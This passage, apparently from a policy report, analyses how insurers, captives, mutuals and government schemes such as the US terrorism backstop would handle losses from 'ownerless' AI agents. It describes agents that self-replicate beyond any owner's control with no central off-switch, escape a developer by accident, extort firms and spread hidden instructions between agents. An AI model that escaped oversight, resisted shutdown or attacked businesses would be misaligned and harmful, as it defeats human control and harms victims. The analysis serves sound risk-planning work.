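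One problem is that insurers' data may be out of date. Trout and colleagues note that claims data can take a year or more to affect prices, while the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. That is about an eightfold increase over a year. Claims may grow much more slowly, but they could still easily outgrow prices based on last year's data.

| Yearly growth in claims costs | Loss ratio if the insurer aims for 60% but uses year-old costs |
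|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 120% |

An insurer can raise its prices to cover steady growth in losses, but it cannot do that for sudden jumps, which may follow the release of new models. Trout and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. They argue that a single release can change the risks for everyone even if the model has no defect.

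They propose that insurers test customers' systems directly instead of waiting for claims. They point out that nuclear insurers priced accident risks accurately in the 1970s with very little data, probably helped by extensive inspections of the plants. Cyber insurers could similarly test how well a customer withstands an AI attacker. But nobody could inspect an ownerless agent the way a nuclear inspector can examine a plant, which is the source of the danger.

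Arrests would not help much either. They may have slowed ransomware after 2021, but an ownerless agent has no operator to arrest. Anthropic warns that replicating models would also have no central point where anyone could switch them off, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Owners and manufacturers would have to clean or patch the infected devices. Cybernews reports that Kimwolf, a network that appeared in 2025, included more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. Kimwolf was not an ownerless agent, but it shows how many badly secured machines are available.

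Human criminals also have limited time. In October 2026, a US firm agreed to pay a ransomware gang, which replied that it was too busy and asked the firm to wait, according to The Business Times. A population of AI agents would run short of computers rather than staff, and could get more by hacking them.

### How AI losses could accumulate

RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could produce large accumulated losses. They include these four, which Hinton describes:

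- **Universal attacks** exploit the same weakness in many AI systems. An ownerless agent that learned to hijack a popular AI assistant could try the same trick on every firm that used it.
- **Common model dependency** means that many firms rely on the same AI model or cloud provider. An agent that disabled the provider would harm its customers without entering their networks.
- **AI as a force multiplier** makes familiar attacks such as phishing faster or more effective without creating a new kind of loss.
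- **Legal shock** happens when a ruling or enforcement action makes a common practice grounds for action against many companies. If a court held that firms were negligent to leave certain flaws open to AI agents, customers could sue thousands of past victims.

Of these four, the force multiplier is already widespread and the easiest to insure, because it mostly raises the number of ordinary claims. Legal shock has happened outside AI. Trout and colleagues note that the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine changed unexpectedly.

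There is less evidence for universal attacks. Researchers have built hidden instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, but Trout and colleagues say such attacks remain demonstrations and none has caused a major loss. They add that developers rebuild much of their AI software every few months, which removes old flaws that could otherwise do damage years later.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none above that. They place loss of control over AI among the catastrophes above $50 billion. But ownerless agents could cost more than $50 billion a year without causing any catastrophe. If they took $6,000 from each of ten million firms over a year, the total would be $60 billion, and each firm could absorb the loss. If a few thousand insured firms lost the same total in one week, their losses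 would be nearly four times the world's yearly cyber premiums.

### When responders run out of time

Unrelated attacks can still become expensive at the same time, because their victims need the same specialists. On 29 October 2026, the Israeli incident response company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June, its chief executive told Reuters in the survey published by The Business Times. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, described "an acute capacity crunch across the broader industry".

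Delay costs insurers money because many policies pay for lost income by the hour. The wholesaler in the earlier example lost $10,000 an hour and had a claim worth $2.57 million. Waiting two more days for investigators would add $480,000, or 19%, to the claim. The insurer would pay the full increase because the 12-hour waiting period would already have passed.

Suppose the insurer of 10,000 firms receives 1,000 claims in a year instead of 500. At $200,000 each, they cost $200 million, or $240 million if shortages make every claim 20% more expensive. The correlation formula used earlier would leave out the extra $40 million, because it covers only whether firms have claims in the same year, not whether the size of those claims rises together. Widespread-event clauses might not limit the extra cost either, because attacks by different gangs could count as unrelated under the policy. Only the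 ordinary limits would then cap it.

A backlog can also outlast the surge in attacks that caused it. If responders can handle 100 cases a week and usually receive 90, four weeks with 130 new cases a week would leave 120 victims waiting. Once arrivals returned to 90 a week, responders would need another 12 weeks to catch up.

Persistent attacks might cause less trouble of this kind than a short surge once the market had adjusted. Response companies have little reason to train staff for one bad month, but they would expand if they expected years of extra work. Until then, insured firms would probably do better than uninsured ones, since many insurers arrange responders in advance. Sygnia was refusing new business, so it would have turned away a small firm looking for help for the first time.

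The evidence from October shows that responders turned victims away, but not how much the refusals cost. No insurer appears to have published figures on whether its October claims were more expensive.

### Four cases

The table applies current policy terms and past prices to four ways in which ownerless agents might cause losses. Its conclusions are inferences, because nobody has seen an ownerless agent cause a loss in any of these ways.

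| Case | Likely effect on price | Clause that matters most | Who would pay most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small thefts, repeated all year | A few per cent | Retention, and the rule for counting events | The firms that lose the money |
| Steady extortion of one firm at a time | Large increases at yearly renewals until premiums cover claims | Ransomware sublimit, coinsurance and required controls | Insurers, who recover the cost from all their customers' premiums |
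| One flaw exploited everywhere within days | Little beforehand, a sharp rise afterwards | Widespread-event limit or exclusion | Victims if the clause applies, otherwise insurers and reinsurers |
| Failure of a shared service after an attack | Small after a short outage, large after a long one | Waiting period, supplier sublimit and infrastructure exclusion | Firms in a short or very long outage, insurers and reinsurers in between |

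Small thefts would stay insurable in principle, but insurers would pay for very few of them because raising the retention costs less than processing thousands of small claims.

Steady extortion by ownerless AI agents would be the loss most like ransomware, and insurers would probably respond as they did between 2019 and 2022. Firms with weak security might lose their cover, and the rest would pay higher premiums for less cover.

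In the third case, suppose 3,000 of the insurer's 10,000 customers use the flawed software, and agents reach 1,500 of them before they can patch it. At $200,000 each, their losses total $300 million, while the insurer's premiums total $167 million. If each policy paid at most $50,000 for a widespread event, the insurer would owe $75 million and the victims would bear the other $225 million.

In October 2026, European governments faced a mild version of such a case. They took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to The Business Times. Because researchers had found the flaws, the governments could act on a warning. If ownerless agents had found them first, the governments might have learned of the flaws only through attacks.

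The shared service in the fourth case might be a cloud provider or an AI company. Three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues, but most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider. A cloud provider would be harder to replace at short notice.

Insurers and customers could also disagree about whether an agent's attacks were steady crime or a catastrophe. An insurer might already try to apply Houston Casualty's widespread-event exclusion to a steady stream of crime, and an ownerless agent would strengthen the insurer's argument, because the agent's copies could count as a single actor. The losses could then count as a catastrophe under the clause, even if the agent had been extorting firms one by one at a constant rate for years and the insurer could easily have priced the losses.

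Insurers would have a reason to keep such a clause even if the attacks stayed steady, because years of regular claims cannot rule out a year in which the agents all exploit the same flaw. Dividing the cover, as Chubb does, would let an insurer charge an ordinary price for the steady attacks and sell a limited amount of cover for a year like that.

### Would AI attacks stop being rare?

*The AI Boom* (Insurance Journal, May 2026), an opinion article, argues that insurance depends on losses being possible but relatively infrequent, and that tools like Mythos are undermining that condition. It predicts higher premiums, wider exclusions and some categories of cyber risk becoming difficult to insure.

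Constant attacks don't necessarily lead to constant claims. Even if Coalition's claims rate doubled every year, it would take more than five years to reach the 60% at which insurance stopped making sense in the earlier example.

The article's argument about time is better. Insurers have relied on a gap between the discovery of a flaw and its widespread exploitation, which gives firms time to patch. If AI closes that gap, more firms are exposed at the same moment. AI also helps defenders find flaws, but a fix protects only the users who install it. According to Trout and colleagues, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to ship 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

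Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are far more optimistic. They predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and they expect insurers to add explicit cover, as happened with cyber risk. Existing liability policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it. They put the US cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion, which is closer to the worldwide total, but the US market has still grown severalfold in a decade.

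Insurers' recent behaviour is mixed evidence for Abraham and Sharkey's prediction. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers may not use a filed exclusion on every policy. Explicit cover exists but is small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models has a limit of up to $50 million, while the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could. Cyber insurance also started small, so the small amount of cover may not count against the prediction.

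Their prediction concerns liability, which requires someone who can be held liable. The victim of an ownerless agent would claim on its own cyber policy instead. In that respect, insuring against attacks starts from a better position than insuring AI liability, because a large market already covers break-ins.

The comparison with cyber insurance holds only in part, because that market grew while exclusions and limits kept much of the worst risk off insurers' books. Its history is good evidence that insurers will price frequent, separate attacks, but weak evidence that they will cover thousands of simultaneous ones. Liability claims also tend to arrive over months or years, which gives insurers time to adjust. They would have no such time if agents exploited the same flaw everywhere in one week.

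Abraham and Sharkey also advise treating AI losses in separate categories, so that difficulty insuring one does not determine whether the others can be insured. This approach suits losses from ownerless agents, because insurers could cover steady extortion by such agents for years while refusing to cover more than a small part of the damage from a single shared flaw.

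## Who pays when insurers withdraw?

If insurers exclude a loss, the victim bears it unless the cost is shared some other way. Large firms can set up their own insurers, and groups of firms can pool their risks. Governments can promise support in advance, as several do for terrorism, or provide it after an attack.

### Firms that insure themselves

Any firm can pay for losses from attacks out of savings, as policyholders already do within their retentions. Some large companies do this through captives, which are insurers they own. The parent pays its captive a yearly premium, and the captive pays the parent's claims.

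Suppose a manufacturer pays its captive insurer $4 million a year. After five years without a claim, the captive holds $20 million and can pay for a $15 million attack. If the attack comes in the first year, the captive has only $4 million plus whatever capital the manufacturer put in. The group bears the whole loss either way, so a captive spreads the cost over time without passing it to anyone else.

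A captive can cover losses that other insurers refuse, such as those from a widespread event, because its parent company has a say in the policy wording. It can also buy reinsurance directly, though reinsurers concerned about one flaw hitting thousands of firms will have the same concern about captives. Captives need a licence, capital and administrators, so they do little for small firms.

### Mutuals

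A mutual is an insurer that belongs to its policyholders. Shipowners have long used mutuals, known as protection and indemnity clubs, to cover spills and collisions. After cyber insurance prices jumped in 2021, a group of large European companies, including Airbus, BASF and Michelin, set up a cyber mutual called Miris.

If 50 firms each pay $2 million a year into a mutual, it collects $100 million. An attack that costs one member $40 million leaves $60 million for other claims. But if a flaw in shared software costs 20 members $10 million each, the claims come to $200 million. The mutual must then pay only part of each claim or ask its members for more money, including the 20 that suffered losses. Such widespread losses are more likely when members come from one industry, because they often use the same software.

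The kind of cover that shipowners' clubs provide can also disappear. Shipowners lost their war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### State-backed pools

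Several governments back pools that insure against terrorism. Insurers pay into the pool, and the state covers losses that the pool cannot. Britain's Pool Re, set up in 1993, began covering physical damage from cyberterrorism in 2018. Currat and colleagues list similar schemes in France and Spain that cover only physical damage, and others in Germany and the Netherlands that also cover other cyber losses.

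Pool Re might pay if attackers made a factory's furnace explode, but it would not pay the wholesaler in the earlier example, which suffered no physical damage. An attack by an ownerless agent would also be hard to fit within the British definition of terrorism, which refers to the acts of persons connected with an organisation that uses force or violence to influence a government.

### Rescue after the event

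A government without a suitable scheme can still help a firm that is already in trouble. In late September 2025, about four weeks after a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, the British government promised to guarantee a £1.5 billion commercial bank loan to the largely uninsured carmaker, repayable over five years. UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, was to provide the guarantee under an existing programme that normally covers up to 80% of a loan. Ministers said they wanted to protect the company's suppliers, which employed about 120,000 people.

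The guarantee replaced none of the lost income. Taxpayers pay only if the company fails to repay the bank, and at 80% cover they could lose at most £1.2 billion. If the chance of default were 5% and nobody recovered any of the money, the expected cost would be £60 million. The agency charges a fee for taking that risk. Suppliers benefited only indirectly, because the carmaker was better able to pay its bills.

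A government rescue costs little when the firm is sound and only short of cash, but it depends on ministers noticing the firm and thinking it too important to fail. In the earlier example of small thefts, 100,000 firms lost about $50,000 each, or $5 billion in all. That is nearly twice the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack, but no single victim would be likely to get a minister's attention.

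### Would the US terrorism backstop cover an ownerless agent?

Terrorism insurance all but disappeared in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the Treasury to paying part of very large losses. The programme has included standalone cyber policies since the U.S. Treasury's *Guidance Concerning Stand-alone Cyber Liability Insurance Policies* (2016), which treats them as property and casualty insurance, according to the insurance brokers' association CIAB.

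The programme applies only if the Treasury secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism, after consulting the secretary of homeland security and the attorney general. The conditions below come from U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the text of the law as amended up to 2019. The right-hand column applies them to an ownerless AI agent that shuts down American hospitals for a month.

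| Condition for certification | Does the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The act is violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure | Probably |
| It caused damage in the United States | Probably |
| "An individual or individuals" committed it | Probably not |
| It was part of an effort to coerce the public or the government | Not unless a person had that aim |
| Insured property and casualty losses exceed $5 million | Yes |
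| It was not part of a war that Congress had declared | Yes |

The word "individual" is the main obstacle. The Act separately defines "person" to include businesses, nonprofits and governments, so "individual" presumably means only a human being. The Supreme Court read the word that way in 2012 in a case about a different law, the Torture Victim Protection Act. Software would not fit even the broader definition of a person. Congress has widened the terrorism definition once, but left "individual or individuals" in place. The 2007 change dropped a requirement that the attackers act for a foreign interest, according to the California Department of Insurance's *TRIA (Terrorism Risk Insurance Act)*.

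Tracing the agent to a human would not always help. If a terrorist released it to force a change in government policy and then lost control, the secretary could reasonably treat the release as the act and the later damage as its result. But a criminal who released it to make money, or a developer who let it escape by accident, would have had no plan to coerce the public or the government. An agent might also issue political demands of its own, but no individual would be behind that coercion.

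The secretary's decision is final, and no court can review it. A secretary who wanted to help could therefore stretch the wording, but insurers would have no remedy if the secretary refused. Insurers cannot sensibly set prices or capital on the assumption that a future secretary will be generous.

Attacks by human hackers may fail the test too. In June 2022, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that even catastrophic cyberattacks might not qualify. *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* (Hermann, 2026) lists the hurdles GAO identified, including proving intent to coerce and locating the damage in the United States. A ransomware gang that wants money from a hospital may not be trying to influence the government.

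Certification also would not add cover that a policy lacks. Insurers must offer cover for terrorism on much the same terms as for other events, and the Treasury shares only losses that a policy covers. If a cyber policy excludes every widespread event regardless of cause, the victim would probably still bear the loss.

### How the backstop divides the cost

The government pays nothing unless the insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year across the industry. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of commercial insurance in the programme. Above that, the Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20%. Payments stop once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year.

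Suppose terrorists cause the ten-day cloud outage from the earlier example, which cost an insurer $300 million. The table compares an insurer that sells only cyber insurance and collects $167 million in premiums with a general insurer that collects $10 billion.

| | Specialist cyber insurer | General insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | $33 million | $2 billion |
| Insurer pays | $87 million | $300 million |
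| Treasury pays at first | $213 million | $0 |
| Treasury must later recover | $299 million | $0 |

The programme pays the specialist but not the general insurer, because the general insurer's deductible is based on its premiums for property and other business insurance as well as cyber. Large groups could therefore have to bear the losses from most cyber catastrophes themselves, even if the secretary certified the events.

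The last row reflects a rule that the Treasury must recover 140% of what it pays unless the industry's losses are very large, so for most events the backstop works more like an emergency loan to the insurance industry than a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* puts the threshold for full recovery at $42.7 billion in 2022. The Treasury recovers the money through a surcharge on commercial property and casualty policies generally, so a bakery with no cyber policy could help pay for losses from an attack on cloud customers.

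The federal terrorism insurance programme has never paid a claim, and it expires on 31 December 2027. The House passed an extension in June 2026. On 28 September the Senate passed a different version, which would run until 2034. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reports that Congress still had to reconcile the two bills. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

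Hermann describes the House bill as largely similar to the 2019 extension. The bill would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days of an event that it had begun considering certification, and to decide within another 90 days. The minimum loss for certification would rise to $10 million in 2029. An amendment to cut the government's share from 80% to 70% lost in committee by 49 votes to 2. None of the changes Hermann describes would extend the program to an attack with no human behind it.

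### Where a dedicated cyber backstop stands

Neither the United States nor Britain appears to have a dedicated cyber backstop. GAO suggested that any US scheme might need to be separate from the terrorism programme and have clearer triggers. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and the cybersecurity agency CISA began a joint assessment in June 2022. According to the Federal Insurance Office (2024), they finished the first phase, on whether a federal response was warranted, in December 2023 and then turned to what form it should take.

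*Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Claims Journal, 2023) reported the "tentative conclusion" of Graham Steele, a Treasury official, that any scheme should deal with catastrophic risk and leave the rest to the commercial market. Progress then slowed, and by April 2025 the Treasury had not told GAO when it would finish. In June 2025, RAND argued that gaps in catastrophe cover justified exploring federal support and stressed the need for better data on incidents, according to *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository* (Livesay, 2025). In May 2026, the Treasury was still collecting comments on cyber as part of its regular review of the terrorism programme, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) responded.

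Currat and colleagues propose that private insurers cover risks they can measure and that public-private schemes cover some of what remains, up to a limit. Private insurers would have to keep part of the risk, and only firms that also buy commercial insurance could get public cover. Currat and colleagues also want governments to announce in advance how much they will bear, even if that is nothing. Such an announcement would have been useful to Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers, who could not have known before the attack whether the government would help.

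CSIS proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Congress would prepare it now and introduce it in stages. The model is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under the current version, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute. CSIS also recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to check firms' AI controls, because insurers cannot price risks without information about them.

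The proposal mainly addresses firms that lose cover for their own use of AI, but a mass attack by ownerless agents could also count as a correlated AI loss. The harder problem would be deciding who contributes, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable AI model, whereas regulators know who operates every reactor.

### Help with steady losses

These proposals would do little about endemic attacks. A scheme that starts at $200 million of insured losses does not help a firm that loses $5,000 at a time, because its losses never reach an insurer. The US terrorism programme also excludes burglary and theft insurance.

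The United States has tried public insurance for persistent crime. In the late 1960s, private insurers were leaving inner cities, and many shopkeepers and residents could not buy affordable cover against burglary and robbery. Congress authorised the Federal Crime Insurance Program in 1970, and in August 1971 the government began selling policies in states where it found private cover scarce. Households could eventually insure up to $10,000 and businesses up to $15,000. Customers had to fit approved locks or other protection, and the government could not cancel a policy because the customer had made claims.

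Few people bought the insurance, and the policies were heavily concentrated in a few places, above all New York. Weak publicity, low commissions for agents and the cost of the required locks probably all reduced sales. Premiums did not cover claims and running costs. The people with most reason to buy were those who expected to be robbed, and charging them the full cost would have defeated the purpose of affordable cover. After years of low sales and losses, Congress let the programme end in the mid-1990s.

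A public insurer for small cyber thefts would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. If it charged each of the 100,000 firms $10,000 a year and fully repaid each firm's annual losses of $50,000, it would collect $1 billion and pay out $5 billion. It would lose $4 billion every year for as long as the attacks lasted. A catastrophe backstop can recover its costs from policyholders in years with few claims, but this insurer could not, because the attacks would be constant.

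The comparison is imperfect, because burglars rarely work in 100 cities at once and fixing one shop's lock does not protect the next shop. Public money spent on finding software flaws or shutting down hijacked machines could protect many firms at once, which favours prevention over compensation.

### Does public cover weaken security?

A firm that expects someone else to pay for its losses has less reason to prevent them, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a firm loses $50,000 a year to small thefts and could halve that loss by spending $12,000 on security. Without cover, it saves $25,000, so the spending is worthwhile. If a public scheme repays 80% of its losses, the firm saves only $5,000 and has no financial reason to spend the $12,000.

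Public cover could also weaken software makers' incentive to secure their products. If customers lose less from an insecure product, they have less reason to demand a safer one or switch to a competitor. Taxpayers would then pay for flaws that the maker could have fixed more cheaply.

One reply is for a scheme to require the $12,000 of security before paying anything, much as the crime programme required locks. Hermann reports that GAO wants any federal cyber scheme to include security requirements or incentives. Such conditions work best against known weaknesses, and somebody has to check that firms meet them. They may also exclude the firms with the least money for security, which often need help most.

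Even without inspections, high retentions restore some of the incentive to prevent losses. If the scheme paid only losses above $40,000 a year, the firm would bear $40,000 without the security spending and $25,000 with it. The $15,000 saving exceeds the $12,000 cost, so the firm again has a reason to spend on security. But the scheme would pay only $10,000 of the original $50,000. For steady losses, a retention high enough to encourage prevention removes most of the help. The trade-off is much easier for catastrophes, because a firm or insurer can bear the first part of a huge loss and still need help with the rest.

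Levies can move the cost away from taxpayers. The terrorism programme's 140% surcharge does this, but business policyholders pay it, not the makers of the failed software. If software companies sold $400 billion of software a year, a 1% levy on their sales would raise the $4 billion that the scheme for small thefts would lack. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same rate, so it would cover losses without encouraging companies to improve their software. Charging more to companies whose software attackers had exploited would give them a reason to fix the flaws, but the scheme would have to establish which flaw had caused each loss.

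If the agents have no owner, a government might also want a levy on the developers of the AI models that the agents run on. The levy would be hard to collect from a developer that gives its model away, has no sales to tax or is based in another country.
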